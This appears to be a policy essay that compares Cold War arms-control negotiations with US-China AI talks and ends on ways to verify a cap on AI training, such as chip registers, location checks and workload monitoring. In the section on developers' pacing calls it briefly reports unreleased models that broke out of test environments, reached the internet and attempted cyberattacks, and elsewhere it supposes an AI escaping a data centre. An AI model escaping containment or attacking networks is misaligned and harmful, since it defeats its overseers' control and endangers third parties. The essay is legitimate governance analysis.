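Congress also threatened to withdraw American soldiers from Europe. Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had argued since 1966 that the United States should bring home many of its roughly 300,000 troops there. In May 1971 he proposed halving the number. The administration replied that a unilateral withdrawal would give up troop cuts that it could trade for Soviet ones. Five days before the vote, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, gave a speech inviting the West to negotiate about troops in Central Europe. The Senate rejected Mansfield's proposal by 61 to 36.

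The talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions opened in Vienna in October 1973. A month earlier, the Senate had voted for another of Mansfield's amendments and then reversed itself the same day. NATO's public aim was to reduce each side to about 700,000 ground troops in Central Europe, beginning with the withdrawal of 29,000 American and 68,000 Soviet troops. Kissinger's private aim, which he acknowledged in his memoirs, was largely to stop Congress from cutting American forces without Soviet cuts in return. American troop numbers stayed roughly where they were. The talks may deserve only part of the credit, because the end of American fighting in Vietnam and the growth of Soviet forces also weakened Mansfield's case.

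The negotiators also had a real disagreement about how much each side should cut. NATO wanted both sides to end with equal numbers, which meant larger cuts for the East. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, wanted both sides to cut by similar amounts, which would have preserved its lead. They also disagreed about how many soldiers the East had. In 1976 the Warsaw Pact reported 805,000 ground troops, and NATO's estimate was about 150,000 higher. Without an agreed starting figure, nobody could calculate the cuts or check them afterwards.

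Min's judgement that both superpowers meant the talks to languish fits this record fairly well but not completely. In December 1975 NATO offered to withdraw 1,000 nuclear warheads in exchange for a Soviet tank army. A government that only wanted to stall had no need to offer so much, although many of those weapons were old and NATO could spare them. Historians also disagree about Brezhnev's speech. He may have helped the administration defeat Mansfield by mistake, or he may have done so deliberately because he preferred American troops in West Germany to a larger West German army.

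The talks ended in February 1989 without an agreement. New talks began the next month and led to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in November 1990. That treaty limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, which are easier for inspectors to count than soldiers are. By then Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to withdraw Soviet forces, and the political obstacles were much smaller.

### The zero option

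In the late 1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach Western Europe. In 1979 NATO responded by deciding to deploy 572 American missiles and offer talks at the same time. Crowds of several hundred thousand protested against the new missiles, including in Bonn in October 1981. A month later President Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviets dismantled all their SS-20s and the older missiles the SS-20 was replacing.

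Many officials expected Moscow to refuse the proposal, since the Soviets would have to scrap missiles they had already paid for, while the Americans would give up only a plan to deploy theirs. The Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, opposed the proposal for that reason. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, was its strongest advocate and preferred no treaty to one that left the Soviets with some of their missiles. The proposal was easy to explain to European voters, and a Soviet refusal would help NATO governments justify the American deployment.

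Officials in 1981 thought that p, the chance of acceptance in the earlier arithmetic, was close to zero. The following summer, Paul Nitze, the American negotiator, and his Soviet counterpart privately sketched a compromise of 75 launchers each in Europe. Both governments turned it down, which was some evidence for the officials' view. The Soviets walked out of the talks in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived.

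Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, changed the Soviet position and in 1987 accepted the elimination of these missiles worldwide, along with shorter-range ones. Nixon, Kissinger and General Bernard Rogers, who commanded NATO's forces, had supported the deployment but warned against the agreement because they thought Western Europe needed the American missiles whether or not the SS-20s remained. Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it, 1,846 of them Soviet.

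The zero option's supporters had different aims, so there is no single answer to whether it was sincere. Perle was content for the Soviets to refuse it. Reagan wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and he went through with the offer when he had the chance. Some of his admirers argue that the treaty vindicated a firm opening position backed by deployment. Others give most of the credit to Gorbachev, who needed to reduce military spending and wanted better relations with the West. Maurer notes that some observers explain Gorbachev's concessions by his weak position at home. According to Cameron, protests in Europe and the United States also helped push Reagan towards serious engagement with Moscow. These explanations are compatible, and the Soviets would probably have refused the same offer again without a new leader.

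### How many inspections for a test ban

The first dispute about inspection concerned underground nuclear tests. Fallout let other countries detect an explosion in the atmosphere from a distance, but a small underground explosion was harder to identify because it shook the ground much like a minor earthquake. American negotiators therefore wanted the right to send teams to the sites of some unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union each year.

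Inspection and the Senate had been slowing a test ban for years. In *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, a planning paper from early 1958, officials calculated that an inspected two-year suspension could not take effect before September of that year, because negotiators would have to settle the inspection terms and the Senate would have to approve the treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing late in 1958 without agreed inspection terms or Senate approval, and the Soviets resumed in September 1961. CNA treats this moratorium as a partial success that then failed. The moratorium left many senators unwilling to trust another promise without inspection.

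In 1960 the United States asked for about 20 inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Seismic research later showed that fewer Soviet earthquakes resembled explosions than American scientists had thought, and by early 1963 the United States had lowered its request to seven. Khrushchev had offered two or three in December 1962. He believed that an American diplomat, Arthur Dean, had told the Soviets this would be enough, but Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. Khrushchev later complained that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three inspections and that the Americans had then made him look foolish by asking for more.

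A simple calculation shows how much the number mattered. Suppose 40 tremors a year remain unexplained, and inspectors choose among them at random and always recognise the site of a nuclear test.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single test | Chance of catching at least one of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 34% |
| 7 | 18% | 64% |
| 20 | 50% | 98% |

The figure of 40 is only illustrative, and real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Seven inspections would have been about twice as likely as three to catch a series of five tests, but three might still have been enough to deter a government that dreaded exposure. The two sides were arguing over how large a risk of being caught would stop a cheat, a question seismologists could not answer.

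Some inspection was needed because seismometers alone could not identify every small explosion. That need shrank as the science improved, and some of Kennedy's advisers did not think the difference between three and seven inspections was worth losing a treaty over. The Senate mattered more at this stage, because Kennedy needed two-thirds of its votes and influential senators were already attacking seven inspections as too few. The Joint Chiefs and the weapons laboratories wanted to keep testing, so a demand that Moscow would not meet also suited them. Khrushchev said that inspectors would be spies. This fear was plausible, because in 1963 the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States and benefited from keeping their locations secret.

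In the summer of 1963 the two governments gave up on banning underground nuclear tests and banned all others. Each could monitor this partial ban with its own equipment, so the treaty had no inspectors. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 after Kennedy promised the Joint Chiefs a vigorous programme of underground testing. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, used the exemption to argue for ratification. He told senators that the treaty might increase American superiority because the United States was better at testing underground, as Cameron recounts.

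### The INF inspections that Washington withdrew

In March 1987, when the Soviets had begun to accept the terms of an INF treaty, the United States proposed the most intrusive inspections it had ever asked for. Inspectors would count missiles at declared bases, watch factory gates and visit other sites at short notice if they suspected missiles were there. US officials had complained for decades that Soviet secrecy made arms control impossible to verify, and many assumed Moscow would resist.

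In 1986 Gorbachev agreed to let foreign inspectors observe military exercises, and in 1987 he accepted intrusive inspection for missiles too. His negotiators asked for equal access to American bases in Western Europe and to private factories in the United States. American intelligence agencies and defence contractors had to consider what Soviet inspectors might see. Allied governments had similar worries about their own territory, and lawyers asked whether the US Constitution allowed such searches of private property. In August the US administration dropped its demand for the right to inspect suspected sites anywhere.

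Washington gave a technical reason. The two sides had by then agreed to eliminate the missiles worldwide instead of keeping 100 each, so a single missile seen after the deadline would be proof of a violation. Testing would also be illegal, so any hidden force would become less reliable every year. These are good arguments, but they do not explain why Washington recognized the drawbacks of opening its own factories only after Moscow had agreed to inspections.

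The final treaty still went much further on verification than earlier ones. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year at declared sites for the first three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. Inspectors also lived beside one missile factory in each country. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, made a permitted missile whose first stage closely resembled that of the SS-20, so the Americans had reason to watch what left it. These parts of the American demand met a real need. They also helped Reagan in the Senate, where he had to persuade members of his own party that the Soviets could not cheat. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5.

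It is harder to argue that the United States needed the right to search anywhere, because it dropped that demand and signed anyway. Some officials had probably used the demand to obstruct an agreement, and others had not thought through what it would mean to grant the same right in return. A government that demands access to every data centre in a rival's territory could make the same mistake. It should first ask its own developers and intelligence agencies whether they would admit the rival's inspectors.

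### How far the records reach

Historians know these cases well because they were prominent and because American archives are relatively open. That makes them a poor sample of arms talks in general, so the share that began insincerely does not show how often governments bluff. The evidence from Moscow is also much thinner, which is partly why American motives look more calculating.

A memorandum may also mislead, because officials write to persuade colleagues, and the Joint Chiefs' opposition to an agreement was not the president's decision. Wheeler mentions that Stalin had a source inside the American delegation at the Yalta conference in 1945, so a rival sometimes knows more than the public about what a government will accept. In 1981, even someone who had read every paper on the zero option would have expected no treaty, but a change of leadership in Moscow led to one six years later.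 The troop talks ran for more than 15 years without an agreement, and one followed within two years once Soviet policy had changed. Insincere proposals can therefore end in real treaties, but in both cases this happened only once there was a government that wanted one.

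## Public and private positions on limiting AI

Outsiders can establish much of what the American and Chinese governments have asked of each other on AI, but seldom why. They have only speeches, a few agreed texts and the recollections of people who attended some of the talks. They don't have internal memoranda like those left by the officials who argued over disarmament in 1955, which historians could read decades later.

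The most direct test of a government's sincerity is whether it would go through with its own terms. Neither government has publicly asked the other to limit training, so this test cannot yet apply to either. Some critics of each government still claim to know what it really wants.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping authorised talks on AI after they met in Woodside, California, in 2023. Four people who attended the first session, in Geneva in 2024, later told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese delegation dismissed the Americans' worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to US export controls. The only participant the newspaper names is an American, Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department. Chinese delegates might describe the session differently.

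Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials "naturally" see a trap in any American initiative to limit a capability. But in November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. In its statement at the time, the White House said only that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That wording would allow an AI system to advise the person making the decision. The agreement probably required little of either government, since neither was known to want a machine to decide.

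Sullivan says he urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the talks and found little interest. That changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software weaknesses on a scale that alarmed the American and Chinese governments. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that the alarm had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel. When Trump visited Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to a new round of talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

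Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two countries held their first session on AI in September, during trade consultations. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the teams, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. Both men also handle US-China trade, so they could easily discuss chips in the same talks. After the session, the two countries agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel. When Trump and Xi met at the White House that month, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

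Bessent described the dialogue's agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the Treasury's text of the speech. The two countries expected to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, discuss how to keep human judgement in command, and alert each other to serious incidents. The agenda contained no limit on training. Bessent also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

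After the Shenzhen meeting nine days later, Bessent described the oral understanding on military AI in two ways. He told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Only the first version clearly covers a drone choosing a target. In Xinhua's broader and vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

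TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor the understanding. They would also have to decide which actions are major and how much a human must do to be "involved". In September the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. This expansion is compatible with the understanding only if "involved" allows a good deal of autonomy.

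The Taiwanese report gives 27 November as the date of the dialogue's next session, but it is unclear whether that session took place. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the two governments have asked for and refused

The American requests have become smaller since 2024. In Geneva the United States wanted to discuss losing control of AI altogether. By late 2026 it was asking for warnings of accidents and an exchange of testing methods, which would not require either country to train less. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri's column in the Chinese outlet Caixin, suggested that the talks turn next to what developers must do before they release a system, but that would still leave training unrestricted.

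China's main complaint, about US export controls, has changed less. China raised the controls in Geneva, and *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), a China Daily editorial published a week before the Shenzhen meeting, accused Washington of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. After the meeting, Bessent said the United States would go on restricting sales of advanced chips, and the Commerce Department has added rules on Chinese companies that rent computing power in foreign data centres.

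Tighter controls are the opposite of an early concession, so they are evidence against the United States wanting a deal to limit training. However, the controls also serve other purposes, and a government that wanted a deal could keep them to trade away later. The agenda Bessent described also includes no preparation for complying with a limit.

Both governments could sincerely want an incident channel, because an AI system that escapes from one country's data centre could attack the other's networks. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the talks are a sham. The governments may also value the side effects. Chow quotes former officials who say that AI safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. These former officials are arguing for holding talks, so their statements are not evidence of why the present administration holds them.

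The American government says publicly that it must stay ahead of China in AI. In June Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*). When CNBC asked him after Shenzhen how cooperation fitted with winning, he answered that the race and the military understanding were separate matters and that "we must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

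Trump has been less consistent. VOA quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. After the Shenzhen summit, he told a Fox News reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they destroyed trillions of dollars of value. He also told journalists at the White House that "whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI. These remarks are compatible if he would accept rules that do not slow American companies. They don't show whether he would accept a limit that slowed American and Chinese companies equally.

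In the Cold War cases, officials often sounded more supportive of arms control in public than they were in private. Today, an administration that talks of winning may instead be more willing to bargain than it admits, because it does not want to look weak before talks begin or because its supporters dislike regulation. No public document or testimony shows this about the Trump administration, so its stated preference for staying ahead is the best available evidence of its position.

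### How rank in the race changes what a government wants

In May, Bessent said he did not think there would be discussions with China about AI if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In June, he told the Economic Club of New York that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, according to a hostile Chinese report on the speech, 观察者网's *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026). The American lead cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States was also ahead in 2024, when the Chinese delegation in Geneva showed little interest in American proposals.

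A country's position in the AI race affects what it stands to gain from a limit. Suppose the benefits of leading in AI are worth 100 points, and an open race carries a 20% risk of a disaster that leaves both countries with nothing. If there is no disaster, the country in front has an 80% chance of winning all the benefits and its rival has a 20% chance. The leader can expect 0.8 × 80, or 64 points, and the follower 0.8 × 20, or 16. An agreement that removed the risk would leave the full 100 points to share, so both countries would gain if the leader received between 64 and 84 and the follower received the rest.

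The room for a deal in this example is 20 points, which is the risk of disaster multiplied by the value at stake. If both countries thought the race was safe, they would have nothing to gain from stopping it. They may disagree about the risk or about who would win.

| What the two countries believe | Leader needs at least | Follower needs at least | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both see a 20% risk | 64 | 16 | 20 |
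| Neither sees a risk | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Only the leader sees the risk | 64 | 20 | 16 |
| Only the leader sees the risk, and the follower thinks it has an even chance of winning | 64 | 50 | none |

In the last case, the two countries together want 114 points, but only 100 are available. So a disagreement about danger, like the one in Geneva, need not prevent a deal, but it can when the country that is behind also expects to catch up.

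Even when some terms would leave both countries better off than racing, an agreement can set terms that don't. If it locked in the current order so firmly that the leader got 90 points and the follower 10, the follower would do better to race, even though it saw the same risk. This is the main difficulty with asking the country in second place to stop where it is.

A freeze on each country's total computing power would preserve the United States' lead over China, because the United States has far more chips. An equal cap on the size of a training run might instead let China catch up, because it has more than enough chips for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. American companies would lose the advantage of training on a larger scale, but they could keep using their existing models unless the agreement prohibited that too. They would also have more chips to run models for customers.

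How far China is behind in AI depends on whether one measures models or chips. In April Bessent put the American lead in AI at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald, but in November he said that China's own chips were probably "many years behind". The Chinese government might refuse a freeze if it looked at the models and expected to catch up soon, but it might want a limit quickly if it looked at the chips and expected the gap to widen.

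China may also care less about this race. Scott Kennedy, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese leaders see several races and concentrate on using AI throughout the economy. Sullivan agrees that they are less preoccupied than Americans with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Remler doubts that China cares less. He points to the heads of Chinese laboratories who say they lack computing power, and thinks China is behind because it has failed to keep up, not because it chose another strategy.

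Offering Beijing a cap somewhat above the size of its current largest training runs could help to settle this. If Beijing really has little interest in the largest runs, it should lose little by accepting. A refusal would be some evidence for Remler's view, but not conclusive, because a government may refuse to give up an option that it does not expect to use.

### Whether China would accept second place

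In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling", or holding back Chinese AI, to encourage a deal that slows both countries. The threat would lower what China could expect from an open race, so China would accept less in an agreement.

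The word "permanently" has some historical support. In 1922 Japan signed a treaty that limited it to a smaller navy than the American one, and in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave. A country may accept second place for years if the alternative is an expensive race that it would probably lose, but it is less likely to do so once it thinks it could win.

The proposal's main weakness is that a threat works only if the target can escape it by agreeing. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent says that it must stay ahead whatever the two countries agree about safety. A Chinese official could reasonably expect the restrictions to continue after a deal, and would then have no reason to sign. Sullivan says Beijing already believes that American proposals for limits are a trap, and the threat would seem to confirm that belief.

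The United States could make its promise more credible by relaxing some export controls as part of the deal, which China has been asking for since Geneva. But every advanced chip China imported would shorten the time it needed for breakout, so the concession most likely to bring China into an agreement would also make the agreement's failure more dangerous to the United States. The two governments would need a way to see how China was using the chips, or a schedule that released them slowly as each side gained confidence in the other.

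U.S. leverage may also be shrinking. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they are allowed to buy because they are trying to develop their own. If he is right that their chips are many years behind, the United States has time to bargain, but the threat will be much weaker if Chinese manufacturers catch up sooner.

### Accusations of cheating and containment

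The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute that has long been sceptical of arms control, offers a harsher account of Beijing's motives. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write that China favours international limits on AI because it "intends to cheat" and because it is behind. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, but the Chinese Communist Party would protect Chinese companies from enforcement, so China could speed up while everybody else slowed down.

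The second half of this claim, that China is behind, is well supported. The first half is an allegation about private intentions. To support it, Dodge and Hochberg cite China's record of avoiding its obligations under trade agreements, German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, and Soviet violations of arms control treaties. They do not quote any Chinese document or official describing a plan to break an AI agreement. A poor record in trade is a good reason for caution, but a government that broke trade agreements may still intend to keep one on AI.

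They also argue that nobody could verify compliance. The same model can draft a legal document and then a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. This is a serious problem for an agreement about how people use AI, but less of one for a cap on training, because a cap limits what large groups of chips do before the model exists.

China's conduct in the talks does not fit the accusation well. A government that hoped to gain by cheating on a cap should be pressing for one, preferably with weak inspection. The Chinese delegation in Geneva did not press for a cap and played down the dangers that would justify it. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang did propose a World AI Cooperation Organization and an action plan for governing AI. Dodge and Hochberg see this as an attempt to write the rules, but they describe the plan's contents as cooperation, technology sharing and governance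 frameworks, which fall well short of a limit on training.

Dodge and Hochberg also underrate how much China may depend on American progress. They write that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its model on the outputs of Western ones. The White House has made a similar complaint about Chinese developers, but it has not accused the Chinese government of approving the practice. If the practice is widespread, an American pause would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to copy. China would still gain ground during the pause, but probably less than Dodge and Hochberg fear.

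The strongest part of Dodge and Hochberg's case is that authoritarian governments have broken arms control treaties on a large scale. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, and secretly built up a huge germ weapons programme. The INF Treaty had many inspectors, and the Soviets destroyed the missiles they had promised to destroy. The United States later accused Russia of violating that treaty, but the alleged violation came after inspections had ended. This history suggests that limiting training without good verification would be reckless, but it does not show that every agreement would fail. Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China chips and manufacturing tools, though they concede that the existing controls leak and estimate that the advantage might last five to ten years.

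Chinese suspicion, which partly mirrors American suspicion, is that Americans talk about safety in order to contain a rival. This has some basis, since the United States offers cooperation while tightening controls on chips. In May Bessent also said that Washington would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into its rules for AI and then "roll those out to the world". A Chinese reader could fairly take that as a plan to write rules for everyone else.

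Writing the rules is a different aim from containment, however, and the United States does not need safety talks to restrict China's access to chips. It began its broad controls in October 2022, before the Geneva talks, and has openly justified them on national security grounds. The talks restarted in 2026 because of alarm about an American model, and Washington's current requests, such as warnings of accidents, would hardly slow Chinese companies.

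The United States and China each suspect the other of wanting to use limits on AI for its own advantage, though neither government has proposed any so far. Either accusation would look stronger if the accused government proposed a limit that suited it. For the United States, this might be a freeze on total computing power, and for China, an equal cap on training with little inspection.

### The developers' calls for pacing

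American developers have gone further in public than either government. An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

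Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace frontier AI development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". ANI reported both responses in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model of its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

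One explanation is that the executives are alarmed. Goldstein and Salib note that the calls followed several incidents in which unreleased models broke out of their test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. Amodei's concern also predates his company's success, since he and his colleagues founded Anthropic because they worried that other developers were neglecting safety. That early concern is better evidence of belief than a position adopted once it was profitable.

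The executives may also be willing to slow down only if their rivals do. Amodei's proposals fit this explanation well. The step that Anthropic took alone was to admit evaluators, which exposes the company to criticism but need not slow its training. The steps that would directly affect speed depend on other companies and governments. Executives could take this position and still be truly alarmed, because a developer that stopped alone might lose its customers and staff to less careful competitors without making the world much safer.

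The sceptical explanation for these positions is commercial advantage. A slowdown helps whoever is in front, which in September 2026 meant OpenAI and Anthropic. Large companies can also accommodate outside evaluators more easily than small ones can. Zuckerberg's lack of enthusiasm fits this explanation, since Meta was trying to catch up. Musk's support fits it less well, because xAI was not in front either, though a trailing company can also gain if the leaders slow down and it does not.

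Publicly calling for limits on AI may commit a person to very little. Elon Musk signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, though he had registered xAI as a company earlier that month. He may have feared AI and still been unwilling to leave it to others.

People at the same company can also disagree. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people would struggle to control an AI far more capable than themselves. He called for researchers to leave the "default path". Two months earlier, the executive he works for had questioned the need for a general slowdown. In the passages VOA quotes, Wang did not say that Meta would slow down.

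A company's response to terms that would lower its rank would be better evidence of its motives. For example, a cap on the size of training runs, set at a level that Meta and xAI could reach, would let them catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Commercial advantage would be a poor explanation if the two leaders supported such a cap in detail, and a better one if they supported only rules that kept the gap as it was.

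A company's actions after its rivals agree to slow down would help show whether it was willing to do the same or was seeking an advantage. A developer that was waiting for others should be able to say in advance which companies must join and how far it would then slow down. Amodei and Altman already agree in principle, so either could now propose a number or a date. Competition law may prevent rivals from agreeing to slow down, in which case a company that wanted coordination would ask the government for an exemption. If a company instead added a new condition each time the last one was met, its conditions would look more like excuses.

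Sincere alarm should sometimes lead a company to act alone and accept a loss. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, but after incidents with its own models, when it also had to consider lawsuits and regulators. A longer pause before any incident, while a rival kept training, would be stronger evidence of sincere alarm. The lack of such a pause would be weaker evidence of insincerity, because an alarmed executive might believe that falling behind would make things worse.

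Companies' internal messages could show more directly whether their private positions on limiting AI match their public ones, as government memoranda did for the Cold War. The messages may become public sooner than those memoranda did, since courts and legislators can compel companies to hand over documents. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has already made public some of its founders' early emails to each other.

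## How a limit on training would be checked

A government would want to know whether the other side was keeping to a cap, whatever its own motives for signing. Inspectors would have to find and count the AI chips, confirm that they stayed where their owners said they were, work out what they were computing, and look for chips nobody had declared. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues is a useful example because it includes rules for each of these tasks.

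### The rules in the MIRI draft

The draft sorts training runs by size. Anyone may carry out a run below 10²² FLOP without telling the authorities. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report the run before it starts, estimate its total FLOP and give supervised access to all of the code and data. The run may use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal, although a new treaty organisation could make exceptions for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

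The United States and China would run that organisation through an Executive Council, which other countries could join later. The council would act only by consensus, so either government could block a decision. The organisation's director could change a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

The draft also regulates chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. Each government would have 120 days to find and register these groups, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. But in an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect that registering the smallest groups would take until the second year.

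Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Scher and colleagues calculate that these chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, assuming they use faster, less precise arithmetic. At the rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second used in the earlier examples, the same chips would need 18 days and five years. An unregistered group of chips this size could therefore do some training that its owner should have reported, but it could hardly complete a forbidden run.

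### Finding and counting the chips

New chips are easier to count than old ones. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI report. Inspectors at a factory could record each chip's serial number and follow the chip through packaging, testing and assembly to a data centre, with a signed record at every handover. AI chips have large, fast memory and circuits for multiplying matrices, which inspectors could use to tell them from phone chips made in the same factories.

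Monitoring chip factories requires the consent of the governments that host them, including China, which has a growing chip industry. Under the MIRI draft, a factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Nobody monitors chip factories in this way yet, but inspectors under the INF Treaty watched the gates of a missile factory for years.

Governments would start by requiring owners of chips already in use to declare them. They would then compare the declarations with the sales records of chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei and of server makers such as Dell. If the records showed that a dealer had sold 5,000 chips but its customers had declared only 4,200, investigators would look for the other 800. Foreign inspectors might see only a sample of these records, enough to test whether the host government had done the work honestly. Scher and Thiergart think governments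 could set up a register of chips and their owners in less than a year.

Some owners may prefer to be paid, so governments could buy their chips or offer cheap electricity to those who move them into monitored facilities. Under the MIRI draft, broken chips count as working until an official certifies their destruction, since somebody might repair them.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the records from chips to the people who use them. Companies that sell or rent out large amounts of computing power would have to check who their customers were, as banks do. This would help because a register of chips shows who owns a data centre but not who has rented it.

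Smuggled chips are harder to trace because the sales records stop at the last honest buyer. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Chinese authorities could search for these chips more easily than anyone else, but other countries would have to trust them to report what they found.

Even a very thorough count of chips could leave a serious gap because, as Scher and colleagues point out, the danger depends on how many chips are outside the system, not on their share of the total. A register that covered 99% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would miss about 200,000. If the missing chips were as fast as H100s, they could carry out more than 600 simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each. Most of the missing chips, however, would probably belong to people who don't want to train a forbidden model.

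### Confirming where the chips are

The simplest way to check that chips have not moved is to inspect them in person. Inspectors would check the serial numbers of a random sample of registered chips, seal the equipment, and install cameras to record anyone removing or changing it. The host state would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, but the inspectors would not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart believe this could begin within a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear facilities with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

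Chips could instead report their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret digital key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location. The result is approximate, but it can show that a chip is in the wrong country.

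Checking a chip's location remotely, using a secret key stored in the chip, would spare the host state many visits. However, anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would stay secret from a determined government that had the chip. They estimate that a reliable system would take two to four years to build. For now, most location checks would have to rely on cameras and inspectors.

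### Working out what declared chips are computing

Most AI chips can both train new models and run existing ones, and the two tasks use the same basic arithmetic, so a chip's location does not show which one it is doing. Workload verification has to distinguish the two, preferably without revealing the developer's secrets.

One difference between training a model and using it to answer questions is how much data the chips exchange. In a large training run, groups of chips process different pieces of text and must repeatedly combine their adjustments to the model's weights. For a model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, one set of adjustments comes to about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Groups of chips that answer users' questions exchange little data with each other. They mostly send out text, and even 100,000 words a second would be less than a megabyte.

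Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into "pods" of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods. If the slow connection carried 10 megabytes a second, sending one set of adjustments to the model would take more than 22 hours, and a large run needs many thousands of sets. Inspectors would check the network equipment, and cameras would show whether anyone changed it afterwards. The host state would have to accept these changes to its data centres, but inspectors would not need to read any code.

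Scher and Thiergart think this check could be ready within a year using existing equipment, and they consider it one of the best options if governments need something soon. However, slow connections might prevent companies from offering services that produce images or video, and new training methods that exchange less data would weaken the check.

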